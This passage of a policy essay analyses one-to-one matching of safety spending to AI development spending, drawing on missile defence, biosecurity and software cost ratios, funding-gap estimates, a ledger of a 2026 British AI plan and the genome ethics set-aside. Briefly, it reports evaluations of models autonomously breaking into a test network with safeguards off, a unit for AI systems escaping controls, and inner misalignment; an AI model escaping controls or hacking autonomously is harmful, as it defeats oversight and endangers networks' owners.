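Defence planners have been estimating *k* for missile defence since at least the 1960s. In 1964 Glenn Kent, an American Air Force officer, led a Pentagon study of "damage limiting", which meant reducing the number of Americans a Soviet nuclear attack would kill. The options included shelters, interceptors and strikes on Soviet missiles. Kent's team compared what the United States would have to pay to save a given share of its population with what the Soviet Union would have to pay to undo the gain. The Soviet Union would have to pay less, and the ratio got worse for the United States as the share to be saved rose. Robert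 McNamara, the defence secretary, used results like these to argue against a large missile defence.

The question arose again with President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defence. In February 1985 Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, set out two conditions for deploying any system it produced. The system had to be able to survive an attack on itself, and it had to be "cost effective at the margin", meaning that adding defence had to be cheaper than adding enough missiles to overcome it, so *k* had to be below one for the next dollar.

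Defending against an attacker's next dollar of spending can cost much more than defending against the average dollar. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, use a standard model in which a defender spreads interceptors evenly over the incoming missiles. If each interceptor has a one-in-two chance of destroying its missile, three interceptors per missile let one missile in eight through. The table applies the model to a defender who wants to let no more than eight missiles through, on average, however many the attacker fires.

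| Missiles fired | Interceptors needed | Interceptors per missile | Extra interceptors for each extra missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 192 | 3 | |
| 128 | 512 | 4 | 5 |
| 256 | 1,280 | 5 | 6 |

If an interceptor costs the same as a missile, *k* is 3 on average in the first row, but defending against the attacker's next 64 missiles costs five times as much as the missiles themselves. A defender who stuck to three interceptors per missile would let 16 missiles through in the second row and 32 in the third. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that the defender could solve this by filling the sky with interceptors, since these would start to interfere with each other. So a fixed matching ratio in missile defence would provide less and less protection as both arsenals grew.

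Nitze's test conflicts with the *k* × *s* formula. When *k* is high, the defender has to spend more under the formula, but shouldn't build the system at all under Nitze's test. I think most of the conflict disappears once we consider how the attacker will respond.

A rival state can answer each new interceptor with a new missile. If it takes *k* dollars of defence to cancel one dollar of attack, and *k* is above one, the defender spends more than the rival in every round and ends up no safer. A terrorist group with $1 million can't keep adding weapons in this way. Even if *k* were 1,000, cancelling its whole budget would cost $1 billion, which a large government can afford. A high *k* is therefore a reason to spend heavily against weak attackers and to prefer arms control or deterrence against strong ones.

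### Biology

The gap between the costs of attack and defence looks much wider in biology. Moulange's account of why the field favours attackers drew on RAND's 2025 paper *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*. Turner's summary of the paper, *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), adds rough prices. Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccine doses for the world, stockpiles and response staff cost billions and require continuous spending.

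Taking $500,000 and $5 billion as round numbers gives a *k* of 10,000. At that *k*, one-to-one spending would be enough only if attackers gained less than 0.01 per cent of what the world spends on biotechnology.

But 10,000 is too crude to use as a rule. The $5 billion would also protect against other attacks and natural pandemics, so counting all of it against one attack overstates *k*. The $500,000 leaves out failed attempts. If nine in ten fail, each successful attack costs $5 million and *k* falls to 1,000. The price of materials is also a poor guide to how many people have the skill and desire to use them.

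The trend is probably more reliable than the level. Jason Matheny made this point to WIRED, describing a falling cost of synthesising viruses and a rising cost of developing vaccines. If the cost of an attack halves while the cost of defence stays the same, *k* doubles, even though each attack is no deadlier. A ratio that parliament had written into law ten years earlier would then be too low.

Some defences could push *k* the other way. Turner lists air and surface disinfection and rapid diagnostics, which work against many pathogens at once, so an attacker gains less by switching to another. Moulange argues that microbial forensics would make attackers more cautious if its findings could stand up in court. That kind of protection doesn't fit into a cost-exchange ratio, because it makes attackers less willing to use what they have bought but doesn't cancel any of it. Dario Amodei, head of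 the AI company Anthropic, also sees an asymmetry in biology but thinks future technology could conceivably shift it towards defence, according to the forum essay *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*.

A sceptic can object that these cost comparisons predict far more harm than anyone has seen. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that the balance between attack and defence rarely changes, partly because deaths in conflict show no long-run trend despite centuries of new weapons. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* replies that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. This seems right, since cheap attacks can still be rare if few people want to carry them out. The same point suggests that a ministry should base its budget on the attacks it expects and not on cost ratios alone.

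### Software

Much more recent figures exist for software, at least for the attacker's costs. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) counts 12 successes in 12 attempts, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

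The network was a serious target. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), reviewers had checked its security design and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. But the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9 points out that no security team was watching and that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. A criminal attacking a real company would have to get a comparable model without safeguards, and would probably need more attempts.

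Because nobody was defending the network, the test gives only the cost of an attack. *k* also depends on how many attacks a given defence stops. Suppose a company spends $1 million on extra security. If that stops a single $168 attack, *k* is about 6,000, but if it stops a thousand of them, *k* is about 6. Neither figure includes what OpenAI spent on building the model, which the attacker doesn't have to pay. In the formula, *s* is large when an attacker has a capable model.

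The company can also use the same kind of model to run practice attacks on its own network. A hundred of these would cost less than $17,000 at the institute's median price. Finding weaknesses has therefore become cheap for both sides. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says that AI lets people find and fix flaws faster than ever. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports his example of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, whose maintainers patched more than a thousand flaws in one month.

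Acting on what the model finds is harder for defenders than for attackers. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes the reasoning of Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official. An attacker's software gets a clear signal of whether a break-in has worked, and automated tools handle such signals well. A defender often can't tell whether a measure has worked. Defenders also make their changes on live systems, where a bad patch can shut down the business as thoroughly as an attack would, so a person has to weigh each step and answer for it. If AI cuts the cost of attacking more than it cuts the cost of defending, *k* rises even though both sides have gained.

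Events in the autumn of 2026 increasingly supported Chismon's position. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but observers had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that by 24 November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said that AI was making attacks cheaper as well as faster. A week later, it described the latest jump in ability in the post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

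According to the November warning, none of the weaknesses that attackers were exploiting was new, so ordinary precautions would have stopped many of the attacks. *k* may well be much lower for the first dollars a neglected organisation spends on security than for the last dollars a well-defended bank spends. An average for "cybersecurity" would hide this difference.

### What happens as both sides spend more

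Garfinkel and Dafoe show that *k* can change with the amount spent, so it can be a mistake to treat it as a number one could look up, even in principle, as all these estimates do. Under a common definition they quote, the balance is 3 to 1 if an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million. This assumes that $6 million would just beat $2 million, and often it wouldn't. For example, a wall along half a border is nearly useless because the attacker can walk around it, so doubling the budget to cover the whole border more than doubles the protection.

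Their model of software flaws gives the clearest example. A system contains a fixed number of flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them at random. Attackers can use any flaw that they have found and the defenders haven't. If there are 100 flaws and each side makes enough effort to find *x* of them, attackers end up on average with

*x* × (100 − *x*) / 100

usable flaws. The table shows the results when both sides always make equal efforts.

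| Flaws each side finds | Flaws attackers can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | about 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | about 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

Matching an attacker's effort can leave a defender better or worse off, depending on how much effort both sides make. When both make little effort, they rarely find the same flaws, so more effort on both sides mostly gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. With enough effort, the defender finds nearly all the flaws and the attacker has few left to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a large enough army can hold every part of the front.

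The pattern matters for AI because better tools raise the effort on both sides even if their budgets stay the same. In the model, AI that makes it easier to search for flaws should help attackers first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender. If the two sides' discoveries overlapped completely, a defender making an equal effort would leave the attacker no flaws to exploit, and a one-to-one ratio would be exactly right.

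The optimistic ending depends on assumptions that look doubtful in 2026. The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search and that finding a flaw is the same as fixing it, although software maintainers already have a large backlog. If defenders fix only half of what they find, attackers have 37.5 usable flaws when each side finds 50, and the number keeps rising to 50 when each side finds all 100. In this model, more searching by both sides eventually favours defenders only if they fix more than half of what they find, so money for repairs may do more good than money for searching.

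In their analysis, missile defence has no turning point, but drone swarms might have one. They leave pathogens for future work, but one of their conditions is a useful guide. The balance is more likely to turn towards defence if the defender can eventually cover every route an attacker could take. Full coverage seems hopeless if each of more than 1,500 pathogens needs its own vaccine, but more plausible if the defence covers the ways diseases spread, for example by cleaning indoor air. Where defence depends on full coverage, paying for half of it may achieve little, so a ratio of one could be wasteful where a ratio of two would work.

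### The case for one-to-one anyway

Supporters of one-to-one can accept nearly all of this and still prefer it. Nobody knows *a*, *b*, *k* or *s* well enough to write them into law. If the rule depended on them, every ministry and company could argue for a favourable estimate, and the companies would have more analysts to make their case. One-to-one needs no estimate and is easy to explain and remember. It is also hard to bargain down, because there is no obvious stopping place just below it, and someone who proposes 0.8 has to explain why it shouldn't be 0.7. The economist Thomas Schelling called such a stopping place a focal point, an option that people who have to agree on something tend to settle on because it stands out.

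The value model from the start of the section offers some support for this. The next table shows how much of a programme's value a ministry loses by splitting a fixed budget in the wrong ratio, if *a* and *b* add up to one. The 2 per cent column represents present effort, using the middle of the estimates for safety's share of AI publications as a stand-in.

| Best share for protection | Loss at 2 per cent | Loss at one third | Loss at one half |
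|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 8% | 14% | 31% |
| One third | 49% | none | 6% |
| One half | 72% | 6% | none |
| Two thirds | 86% | 21% | 6% |

An equal split does little damage when the best share for protection is between one third and two thirds. It beats a 2 per cent share whenever the best share is above about 17 per cent. So a minister who is quite unsure of the best share still has good reason to prefer an equal split to the present position. The rule does badly where protection matters little. A programme that needs 10 per cent would lose nearly a third of its value under an equal split, and for most harmless research even 10 per cent is probably too much.

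One third does about as well as one half in the table, and better if the best share is below about 41 per cent. It is also a round number that people remember. The people who proposed figures for AI safety in 2023 asked for a third or a fifth, which is some evidence against the claim that one-to-one resists bargaining. They may have thought a half was unrealistic before any bargaining began, and one-to-one helps as a focal point only if the other side is willing to start from it.

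The simplicity of a one-to-one ratio is a stronger argument for adopting the rule than for keeping it ten years later, because a number that is hard to bargain down is also hard to raise. In the invented case with a ratio of 5, one-to-one spending would pay for only a fifth of the protection needed, but a government that had complied could say it had done its part. The same would happen in a field where *k* kept rising, as it seems to be doing in biology.

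Much of the damage comes from applying the ratio to each programme separately. Of the two hypothetical $1 billion programmes, one needs $100 million of protection and the other needs $5 billion. If each must match its own budget, the first wastes $900 million and the second is $4 billion short. If the government instead matches the combined $2 billion and can divide the protection money freely, it can cover the first programme fully and put $1.9 billion into the second, which leaves a gap of $3.1 billion but wastes nothing. A drafter who wants to keep the slogan could apply the one-to-one ratio to the total, use estimates of *k* and *s* to divide the money between programmes, and require a review of the ratio every few years.

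## Deciding what counts and measuring the present gap

Before anyone can calculate a matching ratio, somebody has to decide which spending counts as development and which counts as protection. One published estimate is that $250 goes to developing AI for each dollar spent on making it safe, and another puts the figure at $10,000. The estimates differ mainly because people counted different things.

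Some spending, such as teaching office workers to use a chatbot, is neither development nor protection. A drafter can avoid the worst errors by making both totals cover the same technology, activities, places and years.

### Drawing the boundaries

A development total can cover only research, or also include data centres and the cost of running models for customers. Suppose an AI company spends $1 billion on research and $3 billion on serving customers. It also spends $50 million on safety research and $150 million on checking customers' requests for signs of misuse. The matching ratio is 0.05 whether the rule covers only research ($50 million against $1 billion) or everything ($200 million against $4 billion). But if the company counts all of its safety work and only the research part of its development, as it would probably prefer to, the ratio rises to 0.2 ($200 million against $1 billion).

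Leaving out spending on customers may make less difference at a frontier lab. Gan cites one lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 per cent of compute spending went on something other than paying customers, so excluding them would reduce the total by at most 27 per cent.

The choice of what to count matters more across a whole economy. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 459*, gives American compute spending as $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A rule that covered every data centre would therefore require matching money for a lot of computing that has little to do with the most dangerous models.

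Data centres also cause accounting problems. One that costs $10 billion and lasts five years can appear as $10 billion in one year or as $2 billion a year, so the ratio can change fivefold even if the company's behaviour stays the same. If one firm builds a data centre and rents it to an AI company, adding the construction cost to the rent counts the same computers twice. A drafter can solve both problems by spreading the cost over the centre's life and counting only what the final user pays.

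Including private money makes an even bigger difference. On the CSIS figures for the United States given earlier, a one-to-one rule for public research money would require $3.3 billion of protection a year. Covering private investment as well would raise that to about $112 billion, 34 times as much. A rule limited to public money is much easier to enforce, because the government controls its own budget, but it leaves out nearly all of the development that creates the risk.

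Companies rarely publish their safety budgets, so people often count staff instead. In a 2024 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Tom Barnes on How to Build a Resilient World*, the researcher Tom Barnes guessed that safety accounted for 10 to 20 per cent of staff at companies with substantial safety teams, such as DeepMind. That is a matching ratio of 0.11 to 0.25. He guessed that the spending gap across the frontier companies was closer to 100 to 1, a matching ratio of 0.01, partly because many of them had no team working on the most serious risks.

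Staff numbers can overstate safety spending even at a company that does have such a team. Imagine a lab that spends $2 billion on staff and $8 billion on computing. If its safety researchers make up 15 per cent of the payroll but use only 2 per cent of the computing, the ratio of safety spending to other spending is 0.18 by payroll and less than 0.05 in total. Even the staff numbers are low across the industry. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) suggests that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

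Publications are easier to count but probably give a worse answer. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* used a Google model to judge from the titles of labs' research outputs whether each one concerned safety. It warns against comparing DeepMind directly with OpenAI and Anthropic, because a list of papers includes more than the blog posts a company chooses to put on its website. Labs also have a commercial reason to keep their best capability research secret and much less reason to hide their safety research, so safety probably makes up a larger share of their published research than of all the research they do.

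The last choice is which countries' spending to count, and it helps explain the figure of 10,000 to 1. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, an online reference page, attributes this ratio to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The page also compares the more than $100 billion that companies spend on building advanced AI with about $10 million of public safety research, which gives the same ratio. But it lists $10 million for the American government's AI safety institute alone, as well as $100 million for Britain's institute and $50 million for Canada's. Counting all three lowers the ratio to about 625 to 1, still without any philanthropic or company spending on safety.

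National totals can mislead in the other direction. A country with no frontier labs can have a high ratio of protection spending to development spending because foreign companies develop the technology, even though its citizens face the same risks as everyone else. World totals are better for measuring the gap, although a national law has to use national ones.

### Spending that serves both purposes

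Some work makes a technology both safer and more useful. The usual example in AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Researchers originally meant it to make models follow human intentions, but it also made them more helpful and easier to sell. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Barnes described interpretability research as similarly dual-use. A company may want to look inside a model to check whether it is deceiving people, or whether it has understood a customer's industry.

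Moving such an item from one side to the other changes both totals. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on ordinary development, $50 million on work that is plainly protective and $200 million on training with human feedback. The ratio of protective spending to development spending is 0.25 if the training counts as protection, and about 0.04 if it counts as development.

Vaccine factories raise the same problem in biotechnology. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* (2026) lists the opening of Moderna's vaccine plant at Harwell among the year's progress. The plant makes mRNA vaccines, which manufacturers can adapt to a new virus fairly quickly by changing their genetic instructions. That helps in a pandemic, but a company can also sell ordinary vaccines from such a plant every year, and might have built one without a biosecurity strategy.

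AI that finds software flaws is harder to classify because the same ability helps attackers. According to the UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems, including critical ones that human experts had missed for over two decades. The Next Web's *UK puts £130m into AI cyber defence in a £600m+ AI package* (2026) reports that British officials have since used AI tools to find 500 unknown flaws in parts of the public sector. Building the model counts as development, but running it on a hospital's network and repairing the flaws it finds counts as protection.

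In most of these cases, work counts as protection if the funder would not pay for it if the technology could do no harm. An AI company would still train its chatbot on human feedback because customers like the result, so that training counts as development. Nobody would test a model for its ability to help terrorists if models could do no harm, so that testing counts as protection. If the funder would still pay for part of the work, only the extra cost counts. If a vaccine plant would cost £200 million for normal business and £240 million with spare capacity for a pandemic, £40 million is protection.

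Whether a type of work passes the test can change over time. A university project on human feedback might well have passed before chatbots were sold commercially, but the same training in a commercial lab today would not. The test also relies on what applicants say about their purpose, and they have reason to choose the label that brings them more money. Auditors have found mislabelled safety projects in American nanotechnology research, and NATO members have argued for years about what counts towards their targets. It therefore seems sensible for someone with no stake in the total to classify the projects and publish the full list.

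A second question is whether the work would have gone ahead anyway, which economists call the question of additionality. In a report for Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, Barnes looks for research that companies are unlikely to fund. One candidate is inner misalignment, in which a model learns a goal in training that differs from the intended one and behaves badly once conditions change. Barnes's interviewer doubted this example because companies don't want products that fail in use. Barnes accepted the point but said that in practice companies put most of their effort elsewhere. Even for a fairly specific topic, it is hard to know what a company would have funded by itself.

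Additionality, meaning whether spending would have happened without the rule, should affect the credit someone gets under the rule but not the measurement of the gap, because a safety team that a company would have hired anyway still protects people. Suppose two companies each spend $1 billion on development, and one already spends $200 million on protection while the other spends nothing. If a one-to-one rule counts only new money, both must spend another $1 billion, and the first company gets no credit for its existing $200 million. If the rule counts all protection, that company needs only $800 million more. The government can then measure additionality separately by comparing total protection spending with the average of the previous few years. This comparison is imperfect because spending might have risen without the rule, but an auditor can do it.

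### The 250-to-1 estimate and its successors

The best-known measure of the gap comes from Barnes's 2024 report, which Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* introduced. Barnes estimated that for each dollar invested in making AI safe, $250 went to making it more capable, a matching ratio of 0.004. In the interview, Barnes explained that this compares the about $100 million philanthropists spent on AI safety in 2023 with about $25 billion spent on building generative AI systems.

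These two totals aren't comparable, because the first leaves out safety spending by governments and companies, both of which Barnes discussed in the same interview. The British government had committed £100 million in 2023, about $125 million, and companies perhaps spent one dollar on safety for every hundred on capability, or roughly $250 million. Adding these figures lowers the ratio from 250 to about 50, and even that counts the whole British commitment as one year's spending. Barnes considered 250 conservative, if anything, and there is some reason to agree. The $25 billion comes from figures for private investment, which may miss much of what a company like Google funds from its own profits.

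Nobody appears to have published a like-for-like update for 2025 or 2026. For 2024, EA Crux Project compares $131.5 billion of venture capital for AI start-ups with safety funding of 0.0004 per cent of world GDP, or roughly $440 million, a ratio of about 300 to 1. This agrees with Barnes's figure partly by luck, since both totals are broader than his.

In Clark's series, American compute spending grew almost sixfold between 2023 and 2025. If spending on generative AI grew as fast, it rose from Barnes's $25 billion to roughly $148 billion in 2025. Barnes said in 2024 that philanthropic safety funding had stagnated or even fallen, so the table keeps it at $100 million.

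| Comparison | Development | Protection | Development dollars per protection dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023: generative AI against philanthropy (Barnes) | $25 billion | $100 million | 250 |
| 2023: adding the British commitment | $25 billion | $225 million | about 110 |
| 2023: also adding safety work inside companies | $24.75 billion | $475 million | about 50 |
| 2025: Barnes's method, scaled up | $148 billion | $100 million | about 1,500 |
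| 2025: adding safety work inside companies at 1 per cent | $146.5 billion | $1.6 billion | about 90 |

The 250 to 1 ratio could therefore be replaced with 1,500 to 1 for philanthropy alone, or about 90 to 1 with companies included. The second ratio is closer to what a matching rule would measure, but it depends almost entirely on Barnes's guess about companies. If companies spend 5 per cent on safety, the gap is less than 20 to 1. Audited figures from the five largest labs would improve the estimate more than further work on charitable grants.

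### American science grants

Researchers have studied public spending more carefully, at least at one agency. FAS examined AI grants from the computer science directorate of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's academic research. A keyword search of the grants database returned about 1,000 awards for each fiscal year from 2018 to 2022. The researchers drew 100 at random from each year, read the titles and abstracts, and discarded those that weren't about AI. They sorted the rest by main aim: improving AI's capabilities, applying AI to another field, or one of four kinds of "trustworthy AI". They counted grants for university computing clusters as capabilities.

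The trustworthy kinds received about 10 to 15 per cent of the AI money each year. About 6 per cent went to robustness, a system's ability to keep working in unfamiliar conditions or under attack, and about 2 per cent each to interpretability and fairness. Privacy's share grew from almost nothing to 5 or 6 per cent.

The share spent on protection depends on how strictly one sorts the grants. NSF spent nearly $800 million a year on AI, of which about $20 million, or 2.5 per cent, went to programmes devoted to trustworthy AI. Grants with a trustworthy aim as their main focus received 10 to 15 per cent, and grants with at least a partial focus received 18 per cent. If everything else counts as development, the ratio of protection to development spending is 0.03 by the first measure, 0.11 to 0.18 by the second and 0.22 by the third. Someone who cares only about catastrophic risk would want a figure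 much lower than the second or third, since a project that removes bias from a system for ranking CVs counts fully under fairness, and some of the robustness money pays for models that simply work better.

FAS asks readers to treat its estimates cautiously, and the sample is small. Even if all 100 abstracts in a year had been about AI and every grant had been the same size, a measured share of 12 per cent could reflect a true share anywhere from about 7 to 20 per cent. The study found no overall trend, but it could easily have missed one. The figures are also old, ending around the time ChatGPT appeared.

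If 10 to 15 per cent of the $3.3 billion federal AI research budget went to trustworthy AI, that would be $330 million to $500 million a year, or about 0.2 per cent of what the United States spent on AI computing in 2025.

### A ledger for the British AI plan

The British government's October 2026 plan is a good test of these definitions because it funds AI companies and protection together. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published four days before the Budget, sets out four security programmes. The largest is the £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative, with £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures. The AI Security Institute gets an extra £120 million to test new models and develop standards. A National Cyber Shield gets £60 million, including a £25 million challenge fund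 for British AI and cyber security firms. The fourth programme is a £70 million centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

These come to £415 million. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) lists another £206 million, mostly for AI companies and skills, and gives a total of £621 million, though the government never presented that figure as official.

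The table classifies each allocation under two definitions of protection, one generous and one strict. Under the generous definition, every doubtful case goes in the government's favour. All the security programmes count as protection, and so does the AI Economics Institute, because its subjects include AI's effects on employment and job losses are a harm AI may cause. The local partnerships count as neither protection nor development, because they help people use AI without improving it. Under the strict definition, only work on the dangers of AI systems themselves counts as protection. Money for building new AI tools counts as development, even if the tools are for defence, and so does money for spreading AI's use.

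| Allocation | £ million | Generous definition | Strict definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | 120 | protection | protection |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | 100 | protection | development |
| Biological surveillance and countermeasures | 65 | protection | neither |
| Infrastructure vulnerability centre | 70 | protection | neither |
| National Cyber Shield, without its challenge fund | 35 | protection | neither |
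| Cyber Shield challenge fund | 25 | protection | development |
| AI Economics Institute, over three years | 23 | protection | neither |
| Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British firms | 60 | development | development |
| Sovereign AI research procurement | 60 | development | development |
| Local AI partnerships | 30 | neither | development |
| Chip design academy | 18 | development | development |
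| AI challenge prize, at first for health | 15 | development | development |
| **Total protection** | | **438** | **120** |
| **Total development** | | **153** | **308** |
| **Matching ratio** | | **2.86** | **0.39** |

Under the generous definition, the government therefore spends £2.86 on protection for each pound of development, well above what a one-to-one rule requires. It spends only 39p under the strict definition, about a seventh as much, and falls well short of the rule.

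Most of the disagreement is over the £295 million for biosecurity and cyber defence, nearly half of the package. This money mainly pays for using AI to defend against other threats, rather than for defending against AI. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes a lab that will use frontier AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up work on vaccines. Its research will cover a wide range of biological risks, "including those enabled by advances in AI". Britain would want most of that even if AI posed no biological danger, because natural pandemics would still happen. A drafter could reasonably count the whole £165 million under a rule that covers biotechnology as well as AI, but the development total would then have to include public spending on biotechnology research, which isn't in this plan.

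Some of the development lines also cover more than AI development. The chip academy will train people to design chips for AI and other technologies, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh to host £18m UK Advanced Chip Design Academy* (2026). Sovereign AI, the body behind the fund and the procurement scheme, also pays for some protection. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* includes a challenge on testing the security of AI agents. Without a breakdown of the £60 million for procurement, nobody outside government can tell how much of it will go to similar work.

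Counting gifts from companies in full would raise the generous ratio from 2.86 to 4.17. OpenAI has promised the lab £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. But a credit worth £1 at list price may cost the company much less to provide. A rule could count such gifts at their cost to the company, if the company will disclose it.

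Four days later the Budget added two more items, according to City AM's *Budget 2026* (2026). A new National Agentic Security Unit will get £40 million to detect and respond to AI systems that escape their intended controls, and £24 million will improve cyber security in places such as hospitals and schools. Both count as protection under the generous definition, raising its ratio to 3.28. Only the new unit counts under the strict definition, and its £40 million raises that ratio from 0.39 to 0.52.

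It is unclear how much of this money is additional. EconoTimes' *UK Sets £165 Million AI Biosecurity Plan Ahead of Budget* (2026) points out that the government didn't identify which other budgets, if any, would shrink to pay for the plan. The government also didn't explain how £10 million a year for studying AI's effect on jobs relates to the £23 million for the AI Economics Institute. The table leaves out the £10 million to avoid counting the same work twice.

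The plan also comes on top of existing budgets, which favour development much more heavily. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the 2025 settlement provided £2 billion for the government's AI action plan, of which £240 million went to the AI Security Institute. The other £1.76 billion included a twentyfold expansion of public computing for AI research and up to £500 million for Sovereign AI. Adding this settlement to the October plan lowers the strict ratio from 0.39 to 0.17.

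Two other programmes could lower the ratio further. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* describes a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, including £750 million for a national supercomputer. Greenberg reports in *UKRI Publishes ‘First-ever’ AI Strategy* that the country's main research funder will spend £1.6 billion on AI over four years. If all of this were development money and none overlapped with the £2 billion, the ratio would fall to about 0.08. Some of it probably overlaps, since the research funder will deliver part of its programme for the same department that received the £2 billion, and some of its grants may support safety. On the strict definition, then, British public spending on protection is probably between 8p and 17p for each pound spent on AI development.

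## Reserving a share of a research budget

Two large American research programmes have used part of their public funding to study the harms of the technology they were developing. The Human Genome Project, which mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, reserved 3 to 5 per cent of its budget for research on ethical, legal and social questions. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which dates from 2001, has reported spending between 2 and 5 per cent on environmental, health and safety research. A 5 per cent share gives a matching ratio of about 0.05, which is lower than the estimate for British AI spending, so neither programme is evidence of what one-to-one spending would achieve. They are more useful as examples of how to write a rule, because Congress fixed the genome share by law but left the nanotechnology share to the agencies.

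### The genome ethics programme

In October 1988, James Watson announced at a press conference that part of the Human Genome Project's budget would go to studying its effects on society. Watson had helped discover the structure of DNA and was the project's first director at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). *Adapt or perish* describes the announcement as sudden and unexpected. It reflected an old worry that knowledge of heredity would be misused. Eugenicists had used ideas about heredity to justify forced sterilisation in America and murder in Germany, and employers and insurers would soon be able to use genetic test results against people who weren't ill.

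*Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) traces the share each agency set aside. NIH's genome centre started at 3 per cent and reached 5 per cent in 1991. The Department of Energy, the other American agency in the project, reserved nothing until Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a hearing in 1989. It then spent a steady 3 per cent.

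Congress wrote the NIH share into law in June 1993. The *National Institutes of Health Revitalization Act of 1993* set it at "not less than 5 percent", wording that is still in force. The law confirmed a level that NIH had already reached, although some later accounts, including *Challenges and opportunities for ELSI early career researchers*, give the impression that Congress required 5 per cent from the start. Under *42 U.S.C. § 285s. Purpose of Institute*, the director can spend less on ethical questions only when too few proposals meet the legal requirements for funding, and must then certify this to a committee in each house of Congress.

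NIH spent $1.57 million on the programme in 1990 and about $22 million in 2020. By the end of the 1999 fiscal year, it had spent a total of more than $58 million, and the Department of Energy had spent $18.2 million. From 2018 to 2021, the NIH share stayed between 5.1 and 5.4 per cent.

Those percentages are shares of the institute's budget for outside researchers, while the law refers to money appropriated for the institute's general purposes. In 2020 the outside budget was $430 million, and $22 million is 5 per cent of $440 million. If the law also covers the institute's own laboratories, spending more than $10 million there would have brought the share below 5 per cent. A drafter should name the budget line that the percentage applies to.

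The money created an academic field. According to Dolan and colleagues, there was almost no literature on the social effects of a new technology before the programme began, and researchers have since produced thousands of articles and books. Other countries copied the idea. The Dutch government, for example, set aside 4 per cent of a €189 million genomics programme in 2001.

### Whether it changed policy

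Critics have said for thirty years that the programme produced papers and little policy. That is a fair standard, because policy was part of its original remit. *We have never been ELSI researchers* quotes one of the original goals as being to identify the main issues and "develop policy options to address them". Paul Billings of Stanford told Benowitz, in *Scientists Struggling With Concerns Raised By Genome Project Progress*, that the programme had fallen short in creating a "regulatory arena". In 2005, the programme's own advisers concluded that a grant programme inside the federal government could not legally make specific policy recommendations to Congress or the executive in any effective way.

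The programme did have a body that worked on policy, a joint working group that the two agencies set up in 1990. It was first led by the psychologist Nancy Wexler and had task forces on insurance and privacy. The insurance task force sent its recommendations to the Clinton administration, which included them in its 1993 health care bill. That bill failed, but a 1996 law on health insurance stopped insurers from treating a genetic test result as a pre-existing condition in someone with no disease. The agencies paid for the working group from their administrative budgets, so the reserved share didn't fund the committee that gave the programme its clearest route to a law.

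Supporters most often point to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which bars health insurers and employers from discriminating based on genetic information. Dolan and colleagues list it among the policies that the research produced. The link is plausible, since a workshop in January 1991 had named discrimination by employers and insurers as one of four research priorities. But Congress acted 17 years later, and Dolan and colleagues don't trace the steps in between, as they do for the 1996 law. The programme probably helped by supplying evidence and experts, but this record doesn't show whether Congress would have acted without them.

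Another of the programme's successes, on gene patents, is easier to trace. Its research informed a report by a federal advisory committee, which became part of the evidence when the Supreme Court ruled against gene patents held by the company Myriad Genetics. Patenting genes had been generally accepted until then.

Dolan and colleagues respond to the wider criticism by arguing that it would be a mistake to expect every academic grant to affect policy directly. They want the institute to decide whether academics should produce policy proposals at all, and then either train and support those who do or give the job to someone else. This seems right, because a philosopher with a three-year grant has little reason to spend the third year meeting congressional staff.

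### Whether funded researchers will criticise their funder

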